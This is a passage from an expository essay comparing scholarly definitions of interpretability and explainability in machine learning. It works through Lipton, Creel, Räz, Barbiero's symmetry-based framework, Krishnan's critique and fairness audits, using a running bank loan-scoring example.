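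Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it can be proved to always arrive at a single solution. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others, which is why Lipton denies that linear models are strictly more interpretable than deep networks. A linear model is not simulatable if it has too many inputs, and it is not decomposable if its inputs are elaborate combinations of measurements. Even a readable weight can mislead, because it may depend on which other inputs the model has. For example, a model may associate vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether its inputs also include old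 age, infancy or a weak immune system.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides the transparency of scientific software differently, into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Scientists can have one without the others. Researchers on a dark energy survey compared the results of two standard software packages and found unnoticed coding errors, although the intended calculation was well known. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data, which nobody could discover by reading the algorithm or the code. For Creel, a neural network lacks functional transparency if people can trace its every step but don't know why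 it works.

Creel and Lipton classify LIME differently. Lipton treats it as a post hoc method rather than a form of transparency, while Creel thinks it provides functional transparency about a single decision. If LIME lists sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the basis for a flu diagnosis, the doctor learns which features mattered, although the diagnostic system never computed that list.

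Rudin's example about race shows that a model can predict another model's outputs well while relying on a feature that the original ignores. LIME is less prone to this problem than ProPublica's method was because it queries the original model, so an input that the model ignores will tend to get little weight. But LIME can still misrepresent how the model combines the inputs it does use.

### What an output means to its user

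All of these distinctions are about how a model reaches its outputs. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), the NIST report that treats the two as separate requirements, uses "explanation" only for that. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's software has detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

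In another example, a system estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's throat infection is bacterial and advises against antibiotics. An explanation lists the weight the system gives to each symptom and shows how the weights add up to that probability. An interpretation for the doctor is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have uncomfortable side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance.

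The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of how people remember and use information. It holds that people store the exact details (the verbatim representation) and, at the same time, one or more simple versions of the meaning (the gist). They prefer to base decisions on the least precise version that still separates their options. Getting the gist often takes knowledge. Broniatowski imagines two programs that detect malicious accounts, one correct 52.4% of the time and the other 26.7%. A novice would choose the first, but an expert would see that it is barely better than tossing a coin, and that reversing every answer of the second would make it correct 73.3% of the time.

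On this view, a short rule list may be explainable without being interpretable. Broniatowski supports this with a readable model of pneumonia patients that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying. The pattern arose because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. The model helped people notice the pattern, but they needed medical knowledge to make sense of it. Broniatowski argues that such information may help someone correct the model without helping a doctor choose a treatment. This separates the two uses too sharply, because a doctor who learns that the model treats asthma as protective has a very good reason to disregard its advice about asthmatic patients.

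Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, also puts the user into the definitions, but counts the analyst who inspects the system as a user too. The distinction here is between sense-reading, which is making sense of information one receives, and sense-giving, which is conveying a meaning to others. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account that is intended to make something understandable. Zhong then defines separate capacities for the different parts of a system, which the loan network can illustrate:

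- The data are interpretable if an auditor can tell what the inputs mean, for instance whether a payment that arrived one day late counts as missed.
- The model is interpretable if the auditor can understand the mechanisms that matter for the question at hand.
- Post hoc interpretability is the capacity to learn more about the trained network with an additional method such as LIME.
- The result is explainable if the bank can construct an account of the refusal for this applicant.
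- The explanation is itself interpretable if the applicant can understand the letter.

A bank can succeed at any one of these and fail at the next. For example, the auditor may understand the network perfectly while the applicant still can't make sense of the letter.

### Where the authors draw the line

The differences between these authors are easiest to see in where they put the simple formula that LIME fits around a single prediction.

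| Author | Interpretability | Explainability | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasmus and colleagues | The ability to turn an explanation into a more understandable one | Having an account in terms of laws, statistics, causes or mechanisms, however complex | An interpretation |
| Rudin | A model whose form is constrained to be useful or to fit the domain | A black box with a second model that imitates it | An "explanation", though the word misleads |
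| Lipton | Transparency or post hoc explanation | One kind of interpretability, when post hoc | Post hoc interpretability |
| Broniatowski | Whether a person can see what an output means for a decision | Whether someone can describe the mechanism behind an output | Neither by itself, but it may help an expert to find an explanation |
| Creel | Not defined; the subject is transparency | Not defined | Functional transparency about one decision |
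| Zhong | How far an observer can make sense of data, a model or an account | The capacity to construct and communicate an account | Evidence from which to construct an explanation |

Suppose the bank says that its network is explainable but not interpretable. Rudin would take this as an admission that the network is a black box. Lipton would find it nearly contradictory, because a model that someone can explain after the fact is interpretable in one sense. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the statement was true until somebody found the formula. Broniatowski would ask whether the applicant can see what the refusal means for them, which the bank's statement doesn't address. The label for short rule lists also varies, since *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* calls them "intrinsically explainable".

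### Replacing the words with their definitions

Giving the two words different meanings stops each from being defined by the other, but it doesn't guarantee that either definition passes the substitution test. Erasmus and colleagues' definition of explainability passes easily, because anyone with a computer can check whether the network's answer follows from its weights and the input. However, nearly every network counts as explainable under that definition, so a bank could meet a duty to be explainable by handing over a file of 2,650 numbers. Erasmus and colleagues would reply that the duty should have been to make the network interpretable. But their definition of interpretability relies on the phrase "more understandable", and they acknowledge that nobody can judge an interpretation before deciding which features of explanations provide understanding.

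In their defence, a comparison does not require an absolute standard. Researchers could give one group of loan officers the weights and another the formula, and see which group does better. They would have to decide what "better" means, but not how much understanding is enough. Also, a definition of translation does not have to include a theory of reading, and one could say the same of interpretation.

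Zhong acknowledges that "meaningful" and "understandable" depend on the observer, and that the definitions are not measurement scales. Another weakness is that the definition of explainability only requires an account to be intended to make something understandable, so a well-meant letter that no applicant can follow would satisfy it. An auditor can, however, check the record that Zhong wants to accompany every explanation, which gives the source, method, assumptions and limits of each claim. For a claim that missed payments lowered the score, the record shows whether someone read this from the network itself or from a model fitted to imitate it. So far, only Zhong has applied the scheme, without independent coders or a user study.

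Broniatowski's definition of interpretation is circular. He says that to interpret is to derive meaning, which people do by forming a gist, but he defines a gist as a representation that captures "essential, or meaningful, distinctions". Fuzzy-trace theory avoids this problem because it makes predictions about behaviour. If a doctor regards both 5% and 10% as virtually no chance, changing the estimate from one to the other should not affect the prescription, but changing it to one the doctor regards as a real chance should. An experimenter can find out from doctors where their categories begin and end, then test this prediction without defining "meaning".

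Rudin's definition passes the test in part, because the requirement that a loan score never fall when income rises can be checked without relying on "understand" or any related word. But "useful to someone" is too broad. An engineer might limit a network's size so that it fits on a phone, which is a useful constraint on its form but does not make it easier to follow. *No silver bullet* says that the popular term "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and its full title adds that such models "must be explained" themselves. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* describes them as raising "no intelligibility issues", which is no better as a definition.

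Rudin answers that no all-purpose definition is possible, because different fields need different constraints, and that experts in each field should choose their own. The constraint can be exact, such as the number of rules in CORELS. This is a good answer to the charge of vagueness, but the experts still need evidence that their constraint helps the people who use the model. To support short models, Rudin cites research finding that people can hold about seven items in mind.

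Of Lipton's three kinds of transparency, algorithmic transparency can be checked, since mathematicians can prove that a training procedure always reaches a single solution. Decomposability cannot be checked as defined, because it requires every part to have an "intuitive explanation" but does not specify for whom. Lipton could fairly object that the essay is an argument against using the word "interpretable" without a definition. Lipton wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to choose a specific meaning and show that the model fits it.

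Creel mostly writes of knowledge instead of understanding, which is easier to test. To find out whether someone knows which algorithm a program carries out, one can ask them to state its rules and check whether those rules give the same results as the program. Structural transparency is harder to test, because Creel says it requires people not only to read the code but to "understand how the code as written brings about the result". But Creel values transparency largely because it helps people find faults, so one possible test is to plant an error in the program and see whether the people who claim to understand the code can find it.

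## Definitions by what a person can do with a model

An observer doesn't need to settle what understanding is to record whether a person finds a planted error. Some authors define interpretability by an ability of this kind, usually the ability to predict what the model will do. Prediction was also the task in one of the experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed.

### Predicting the output

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from its input. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo made this their criterion of interpretability in 2016. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, their test was whether users could predict the method's output correctly and efficiently. Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Interpretability*, paraphrases this as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the result. He changes a yes-or-no criterion into a matter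 of degree and drops the word "efficiently".

Efficiency matters because anyone who can multiply could work out the loan network's decisions from its weights, given enough time. The 2,650 multiplications would take about three hours and forty minutes at five seconds each.

Kim and colleagues' criterion passes the substitution test. "The loan network is interpretable" becomes "a loan officer can correctly predict the network's decisions within a minute", and the bank can test this by giving its officers some applications. It has to choose the applications carefully, because if the network refuses nine in ten of them, an officer who always predicts a refusal will be right 90% of the time.

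Lipton defines simulatability more strictly, requiring the person to work through the model's own calculation. An officer who knows the loan formula can predict every decision of the loan network in seconds without seeing any of its weights, so the network meets Kim and colleagues' criterion but not Lipton's. Knowing the formula may be enough for a regulator, but it is little help to an engineer who has to repair the network.

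### What makes a simple model easy to grasp

The criterion doesn't explain why people find some models easier to predict than others. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, looks for the reason in models that computer scientists already consider interpretable. Räz focuses on how well people understand the whole function from inputs to outputs, which requires them to grasp it. But Räz warns that replacing "interpretable" with "graspable" "would only move the challenge", so grasping needs its own criteria. Feeling that you understand a model is not enough, because people must be able to teach others to grasp it and check that those others do.

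Räz takes two criteria from the philosophical literature. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski propose that people grasp a representation to the extent that they can reason about it, manipulate it, or infer from it what would happen if things were different. An officer uses the loan formula this way when they work out that the refused applicant, who scored 2, would have scored 5 with one fewer missed payment. De Regt and Dieks ask whether someone can anticipate the qualitative consequences without calculating, as when an officer sees that a higher income never lowers the score.

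Linear models do well on both criteria. They have the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

and the loan score is an example with β = 0 and weights of 2 and −3. Räz lists four properties that make such models graspable:

- The graph is flat. It is a line for one input and a plane for two, so people can picture it.
- Each weight has an intuitive meaning, namely how strongly its input counts.
- The inputs contribute separately, so a missed payment costs 3 points at any income.
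- The same change in an input has the same effect everywhere. Anyone who has seen what an extra 10,000 of income does to one applicant's score knows what it does to every other score.

Only linear models have the last property. Räz limits the analysis to continuous outputs, which matters in the loan example because the score is linear but the decision is not. An extra 10,000 turns a refusal into an approval only for applicants who scored at least 2 and less than 4.

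Some of these properties are visible in the notation, and Räz adds to the philosophers' criteria that people also grasp a function through how it is written. This would explain why the formula is easy to grasp and the network is not, even though the two can make the same decisions.

Decision trees work differently. Räz discusses CART, a standard method for growing them. It tries every way of splitting the data in two at some value of one input, predicts the average outcome on each side, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest error. It then repeats this within each part, and finally prunes the tree to balance accuracy against size. The result is

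f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

where the Rᵢ are the regions into which the tree divides the cases, cᵢ is the prediction for a region, and I is 1 if the case lies in that region and 0 otherwise. Imagine a tree that predicts how much of a loan a borrower will repay. It predicts 50% for anyone with more than one missed payment. For everyone else it predicts 95% if their income is above 25,000 and 80% if it is not.

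People can follow these branches easily, and a textbook that Räz quotes suggests that medical scientists like trees because they mimic how a doctor thinks. But a person can't infer from the tree's behaviour in one region how it behaves elsewhere. For a borrower with no missed payments, raising the income from 40,000 to 50,000 leaves the prediction at 95%, and nobody could predict the jump at 25,000 from that. To grasp a tree, a person has to start with the whole division into regions, whereas with a linear model they can start from a single change. People can also grasp a tree only while it is small, and a tree that grows without limit can fit any finite set of data perfectly, however complicated the pattern.

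Räz finds no mathematical property that explains why both linear models and small trees are interpretable. Small trees are in general neither linear nor continuous, and their predictions can rise and then fall as an input increases. The only functions that both a linear model and a tree can represent are constants, so a model that gave every bank applicant the same score would be maximally interpretable but useless.

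Two more flexible kinds of model keep some of these advantages. A generalised additive model (GAM) has the form

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

in which each input has its own curve instead of a fixed weight. The loan score could rise steeply with income up to 30,000 and then level off. The constant slope is gone, but the inputs still contribute separately, so the bank can plot each curve and read it without thinking about the others.

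Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) use bent lines, written (X − t)₊, which are zero up to the point t and rise steadily after it, together with their mirror images. The method can also multiply bent lines for different inputs. For example, a loan score might include the term

−(missed payments − 1)₊ × (4 − income)₊

with income in tens of thousands. A borrower with three missed payments and an income of 20,000 loses 2 × 2 = 4 points, while one with three missed payments and an income of 50,000 loses nothing. The cost of a missed payment now depends on income, so the inputs no longer contribute separately. What survives is a way of sorting the terms. One can collect those that involve a single input, then those that involve two, and so on, which shows which inputs interact. People can then plot the parts with one or two inputs.

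MARS balances accuracy against a measure of complexity that penalises both extra variables and extra splits. No theory determines how many extra splits should count as much as one extra variable, so the weighting is a practical choice.

Räz derives four dimensions of interpretability from these cases: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far the response to a single input departs from a straight line, and how inputs interact. These don't combine into one score. GAMs allow complicated curves but no interactions, while MARS allows interactions between simple pieces, so neither is more interpretable in every respect. A small tree can combine four inputs along one branch and remain easy to follow, because each step is a yes-or-no question, so the limit need not be interactions between two inputs, even though people cannot plot more. Deep networks for images are at the difficult end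 of all four dimensions.

Lipton took the variety of meanings as a sign that interpretability is ill-defined. Räz answers with a comparison to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof, yet people can check whether a given proof is acceptable. The comparison is a little weak, because mathematicians agree that a conclusion must follow from its premises, and Räz has no equally firm standard for grasping a model. Anyone can verify that the inputs of a generalized additive model (GAM) contribute separately. Räz also claims that this helps people grasp the model, but supports the claim by analysing the models and citing textbooks, without testing it on people.

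### Translating and predicting

Pietro Barbiero and various colleagues have tried to state a common standard mathematically. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* they call it inference equivariance. The loan network represents an applicant as a pair of numbers, such as (4, 2), and a decision as 0 or 1. A translation τ turns (4, 2) into "an income of 40,000 and two missed payments" and 0 into "refuse". Let m be the network and h the loan officer's own way of reaching a prediction.

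There are two routes from the numbers to a decision in words. One can run the network first, which gives m(4, 2) = 0, and translate the result as "refuse". Or one can translate first and let the officer predict. An officer who knows the formula works out 8 − 6 = 2 and also arrives at "refuse". The network is interpretable to this officer if the routes agree for every possible applicant:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for all x

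An officer who thinks that a missed payment lowers the score by only 1 point would calculate 8 − 2 = 6 and predict an approval, so the equation does not hold for that officer.

Because h belongs to a particular person, a model can be interpretable to one officer and not to another. It can be partly interpretable if the routes agree for only some applicants. Barbiero's group concludes that every function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user. They treat Kim and colleagues' criterion and Miller's definition, which is based on understanding the cause of a decision, as special cases of their own.

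Five months later, in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, the group conceded that correct prediction is "essential (but not enough)". They identified three gaps in the definition and proposed another symmetry for each. A symmetry is something that stays the same under a certain transformation.

One difference between the loan network and a model that takes images is the number of possible inputs. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000 in whole thousands and missed payments from 0 to 20, the loan network has 201 × 21 = 4,221 possible applicants, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels. At a billion images a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

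Information invariance is meant to repair this. It requires a summary Z of the input X that is much smaller but keeps everything relevant to the output Y:

I(Y; X | Z) = 0, with H(Z) ≪ H(X)

H measures how much uncertainty there is in a variable, and the equation means that someone who knows Z can learn nothing more about the output from the full input. If three yes-or-no features of an image determine its class, a person has only eight cases to check. Those checks cover the step from features to class, but not whether the network detects the features correctly in the pixels. For an existing network, someone also has to show that no other information affects the class. Designers of a new model can guarantee this by making the output depend only on the features.

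Bad translations are another gap. Suppose that the network's second input counts payments more than thirty days late, and the bank translates it as "missed payments". An officer who counts a payment one day late as missed will have different borrowers in mind. Concept-closure invariance excludes such translations. It treats a concept as a set of descriptions T paired with a set of objects M, such that

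T = γ(M) and M = β(T)

Here β(T) is the set of objects that fit every description in T, and γ(M) is the set of descriptions that fit every object in M. A translation is sound if the new description fits the same objects as the old one.

Even so, a mistake can go unnoticed. If a bank counts missed rent and missed card payments separately and deducts 3 points for either, an officer who mixes up the two labels will predict every decision correctly but give applicants the wrong reasons. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* contains a similar example, in which the names for the digits zero and one are swapped and the two routes still agree. It acknowledges that the correct labels cannot be recovered from such data without further information, such as labelled examples of each concept.

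The remaining gap is that someone may predict a model's outputs without understanding its internal behaviour. Structural invariance therefore requires the model to have a form that the user can reason with, such as being linear. In the group's notation, a mapping F: Im → Hm takes the models that are interpretable for a user to that user's mental models, and it has to preserve structural properties of this kind. Their example is a model whose output depends on

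x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

where both inputs are 0 or 1. The expression equals 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. They imagine a student who can only add up weighted inputs. No choice of weights works, because if either input alone raises the total far enough for a "yes", both together raise it further still. A researcher who can also reason with bent lines has no such difficulty, so the model is interpretable to the researcher and not to the student.

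On this account, having few weights is one way to make a model interpretable, but it does not define interpretability. Linearity, too, is useful only to people who think in linear terms.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

The list of symmetries soon changed. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, June 2026) has three, and derives them from premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. Other premises would lead to a different theory, much as changing Euclid's postulates leads to a different geometry.

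The premise of concept alignment is that the model and the user agree about what each concept means. If z is a case and g is a change that raises the user's score for a concept, it must also raise the model's score c:

c(g·z) > c(z)

If an officer regards one borrower's payment record as worse than another's, the model has to rank the two records the same way, but it can score them on any scale.

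Concept-prediction dependency means that nothing except the shared concepts may affect the output. For every change g that leaves those concepts as they were,

f(g·z) = f(z)

so an applicant who moves house with the same income and payment record must keep the same score. Barbiero and colleagues also measure how badly a model violates this, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the bank's score secretly adds 1 point for each step on a rating of postcodes. The weights are then 2, −3 and 1, and their squares add up to 14, of which the shared concepts account for 13. The violation is 1 − 13/14, or about 0.07. The size of this number depends on the units, since measuring income in thousands would raise it to about 0.10, but it is zero only if the postcode has no effect.

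Hypothesis space alignment restricts how the model may combine the concepts. For a user who thinks in linear terms, the output at any point has to equal the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side:

f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

With no missed payments, incomes of 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 give scores of 6, 8 and 10, and 8 is the average of 6 and 10. The decision fails this test. If 1 stands for approval, incomes of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 give 0, 1 and 1, and the average of the outer two is one half, not 1. A user who thinks in steps would need a different condition, which Barbiero and colleagues also provide. They place simulatability, the ability to predict outputs, under this premise. That ability was the entire definition in August 2025 and is now part of one of three requirements.

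Linear models and decision trees are Räz's best examples of interpretability, but under these requirements Barbiero and colleagues mark them as failing all three symmetries, because nothing in how the models are built ensures that the inputs are concepts the user shares. The disagreement is partly a difference in scope, since Räz asks how people grasp a function once they have its inputs, and sets aside how those inputs relate to the world. The loan formula gets the same verdict under both accounts, provided that the officers' definition of a missed payment matches the one used in the data.

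The measures can reveal faults in a model even when its answers are fluent. Barbiero and colleagues coloured copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red and tested how three models that process both images and text ranked them. The rankings mostly disagreed with one another and clearly differed from the correct order. For two of the models, swapping the positions of the images could change the answer. In another test, they asked the language model Qwen2.5 to write out its reasoning along with a prediction. The violation of concept-prediction dependency was above 0.8, which suggests that the written steps had little to do with how the model arrived at its next word.

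Their boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. To support it, they trained small language models on simple stories. A model that predicted each word from 623 concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). Adding a component that could use everything else in the text closed most of the gap. The researchers trained this component so that it could not influence the concept-based part, so anyone can separate the two. But while the extra component is switched on, the predicted word can change even when no concept has changed, which violates concept-prediction dependency. The experiment is good evidence that an accurate model can contain an interpretable one, but it doesn't show that the accurate model is itself interpretable.

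### Perfect prediction from a memorised table

A loan officer could memorise all 4,221 of the loan network's decisions as a list. The officer would then predict every decision correctly and instantly, so the network would be interpretable by Kim and colleagues' criterion, and inference equivariance would hold. But the officer might never have noticed that a missed payment offsets 15,000 of income, or even that income counts in the applicant's favour.

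The criteria that Räz borrows only partly handle this case. The officer can say what would have happened with one fewer missed payment by recalling a different line of the list. Other questions do show the difference between recalling the list and knowing the formula. The list has no answer for an applicant who earns 250,000, and it is useless if the bank reduces the penalty for a missed payment from 3 points to 1. Someone who knows the formula can work out that the refused applicant would then score 6 and get the loan. An appendix to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* includes a similar requirement, that users can change a model's parameters and still follow the result. A definition based on ability therefore needs to include more than prediction on familiar cases.

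Prediction is probably also not essential to every kind of understanding. A programmer may know what each line of a chess program is for and still lose to it regularly. If they could predict its moves quickly, they could play as well as it does. But they can find a fault or change the program's style of play, and these abilities are just as easy to test. A person may have prediction or either of these abilities without the others, which raises the old objection to operational definitions that each procedure defines its own concept.

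Structural invariance would exclude the memorised list if lists were not among the officer's mental models. But Barbiero's group takes the user's mental models as given and does not say how to identify them. In their example, the student fails because the student can reason only in linear terms. A real student could learn the four possible cases in a few seconds, and the mathematics cannot determine whether that would count as a mental model. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the choice of premises calls for studies of users, and argue that once someone has fixed the premises, checking whether a model satisfies them needs no further study. This division is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part to the studies. In the substitution test, "interpretable" becomes "of a form that this user can tractably reason about", and no one can complete the test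 until someone has observed what the user can do.

Murphy (2023), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, denies that interpretability has a universal mathematical definition, and adds that "there never will be" one. Barbiero's group quotes this in order to reject it. As they present the objection, interpretability depends on the user and the task, and the field has produced long lists of desirable properties instead of converging on principles. (Been Kim, the first author of the 2016 criterion, and Finale Doshi-Velez both helped to write chapters of Murphy's book.)

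*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* responds that the lack of a formal basis has caused much of the confusion, and that a few principles are enough to derive the properties on those lists. It adds that dependence on the user is no obstacle, because three of its four symmetries refer explicitly to a human. A universal formula can include a variable for the user, just as a formula for a safe dose can include the patient's weight.

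This answers part of the objection by showing that a definition can be both exact and relative to a person. But a doctor can weigh the patient, and nobody has a comparable way to measure a loan officer's mental models. The group itself had called its first definition "not universal", and it went from one condition to four and then to three in less than a year. When critics suggest that the symmetries may not capture everything, the group replies that new ones can be added to the framework. That is reasonable for a young theory, but if every counterexample can lead to another symmetry, it becomes hard to say what would count as evidence for Murphy.

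## The proposal to replace the word with the aims behind it

If every definition of interpretability leaves a word undefined or needs another repair, perhaps people should ask for something else. Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability as a means to some other aim. For instance, the regulator wants to know whether the bank's network discriminates, while the bank's owners want to know whether it correctly predicts who will repay. Krishnan proposes that they pursue those aims directly, by whatever method works.

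### Judging a definition without a prior concept

Computer scientists often formally define interpretability as a technical property, such as having a small number of rules. Krishnan objects that we can't assess such a definition without an adequate account of the concept itself, which nobody has. Anyone can check whether a model has fewer than ten weights, or whether its inputs contribute separately. But it is circular to say that interpretability is whichever of these properties makes models understandable. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of Krishnan's paper, adds that it is unclear what people are supposed to understand: the prediction, the workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it.

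In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) similarly complains that methods of explanation "lack a well-defined goal" until someone says what it is to understand a model. Páez wants to supply that account of understanding, whereas Krishnan wants to do without one.

Krishnan's argument requires too much in the easy cases. We can see that a short formula with meaningless inputs refutes the ten-weight definition without having a finished concept of interpretability. Räz also finds that interpretability can be clearly explicated for particular classes of model, even though it comes about differently in each. Krishnan could accept this and still drop the word. If the important property of additive models is that their inputs contribute separately, a regulator can require that property without calling it interpretability. But the regulator would need a reason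 to choose this property over another, presumably an aim that it serves.

### Auditing the bank from its decisions

Krishnan argues that if interpretability is only one way of reaching an aim, treating it as the problem "artificially constrains the solution space". This argument does not depend on the word "interpretability" being vague. According to Beisbart and Räz, the aims Krishnan has in mind are justifying models, dealing with bias and discrimination, and combining a model's judgement with a person's.

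In discussing justification, Krishnan imagines asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired. A trace through the loan network's 2,650 weights would similarly show how the refusal came about, but not whether the bank was right to refuse. The bank could justify the refusal better by showing how often past borrowers with similar figures failed to repay.

Discrimination is the clearest example. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe tests of fairness that they call oblivious, because these tests depend only on each person's group, the model's prediction and the actual outcome. With two groups, two decisions and two outcomes, an auditor needs just eight counts. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to the bank, half of them from each of two ethnic groups:

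| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 320 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Group B | 240 | 60 | 40 | 160 |

The network approves 340 of the 500 applicants in group A (68%) and 280 of the 500 in group B (56%). It therefore fails a test called demographic parity, which requires

P(approve | A) = P(approve | B)

It passes another test, equalized odds, which requires the groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay and, separately, among those who would default. In both groups, 80% of those who would repay are approved, as are 20% of those who would default. The auditor can work all this out without seeing the weights. Getting the counts is harder in practice, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it couldn't learn that from the weights either.

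The example also shows a drawback of the proposal. "Discrimination" needs a definition too, and the two tests give different answers about whether this network discriminates. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) note in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that researchers have found it difficult to agree on a single measure. This dispute is clearer than the one about interpretability, however, because both tests are exact and the parties know what they disagree about.

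### What the audit cannot show

Suppose everyone in ethnic group A lives north of a river and everyone in ethnic group B lives south of it. One bank takes 2 points off the score of every applicant who lives in the south, and another takes 2 points off the score of every applicant in group B. The banks make the same decision on every application, so their records are identical, and no statistic calculated from those records can show which bank uses ethnicity. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) proves a general result of this kind with two examples in which the observable data have the same distribution, although the protected attribute (ethnicity, in the case of the banks) influences the decision in only one.

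An auditor who can submit invented applications can do better than one who has only the records. If the auditor takes an applicant from the north and changes only their group from A to B, the score falls by 2 at the second bank and stays the same at the first. If the model is small, a computer can compare every such pair. The loan network has 4,221 possible applicants, so if the bank added ethnic group as a third input, there would be 4,221 pairs to compare. These tests don't require an account of the network's inner workings, so the limits of the records are not yet an argument for interpretability.

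Some of what the audit misses lies outside the model. Kilbertus and colleagues recall that Hardt, Price and Srebro constructed two social scenarios that people would judge differently but that produce identical data. In the loan example, group B might miss more payments in one town because employers there won't give its members steady jobs, and in another because many of them work in fishing, which pays irregularly. The bank's network and records could be the same in both towns. Someone would have to investigate the towns to find the difference, because understanding the network's weights would not reveal it.

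But an audit finds only the faults someone thought to test for. An auditor who compared the pneumonia model's predictions by race and sex could easily have missed that it treated asthma as protective. People noticed this because they could read the model.

### Motives that pull apart

Lipton lists five motives behind the demand for interpretability:

- Trust. If this only means confidence that a model performs well, Lipton points out, evidence of its accuracy should be enough and interpretability would serve no purpose. But people may also want to feel at ease with a model, or to know that it makes mistakes only where a person would.
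- Causality. Researchers hope that the associations a model has learned will suggest causes for them to test, as an association between smoking and lung cancer did.
- Transferability. People want to know whether a model will still work when conditions differ from those in its training data, for example in a recession.
- Informativeness. A person making a decision may want more than the output, such as similar past cases.
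- Fair and ethical decisions. Accuracy offers little assurance about these.

Informing people about a model can make it transfer less well. Lipton's example is FICO, an American credit-scoring company, which cites interpretability as a reason for using a fairly simple kind of model. One input is a person's debt ratio, which borrowers can improve by asking for a higher credit limit. If someone owes 5,000 on a limit of 10,000, raising the limit to 20,000 cuts the ratio from 50% to 25%, though the debt is unchanged. The more clearly a bank explains such an input, the more applicants can do this, and the less well the ratio may predict who will repay. A bank told only to "make the model more interpretable" would not know how much accuracy to give up to inform applicants.

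Trust and fairness can also conflict. Lipton notes that colleges have attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as leadership, and that these explanations often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Such an explanation may win people's trust and make the unfairness harder to find.

These conflicts support Krishnan's advice to name the aim. Lipton also suggests that richer measures of performance could reduce the need for interpretability in some cases. But he explains that some aims, such as making ethical hiring decisions, are hard to express as a function, and if people could write that function, they would train the model to satisfy it. Asking to see how a model works is a reasonable way to look for problems that nobody can yet specify.

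In medicine, *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) starts from the aims and keeps interpretability as one possible way to achieve them. Grote holds that opacity is a problem insofar as it may undermine two purposes: ensuring that a model generalises, and getting the best decisions from clinicians and machines together. Explainable AI then competes with other remedies, including models that are interpretable by design and reliabilism, which relies on evidence that the model is dependable.

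### Judging research by the decisions it enables

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), cites Krishnan among the critics who see little practical impact in interpretability research. They want to keep the field but change how people judge it. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, and they count only decisions that people would not otherwise have made.

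They rate such work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Suppose a researcher finds that a single missed payment often decides whether the loan network approves someone. If the researcher adds only that this "could inform lending policy", the work rates low on both. A more concrete proposal would be for officers to recheck the payment records of refused applicants who scored at least 1, since one fewer missed payment would have got them the loan. A trial in which these checks corrected mistakes without increasing defaults would validate the proposal.

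Orgad and colleagues place work on AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any person, high on both dimensions. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program and taught them to grandmasters. Orgad and colleagues don't ask that all research be actionable at once. They also value work that is low on both dimensions, such as an early account of how parts of a language model act as a memory, because that account led others to methods for editing what a model has stored.

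Their most demanding proposal is to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives as well as with one another. On the AxBench benchmark, changing the prompt or training the model further often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Such comparisons follow Krishnan's advice because they set an aim and test any method that might achieve it.

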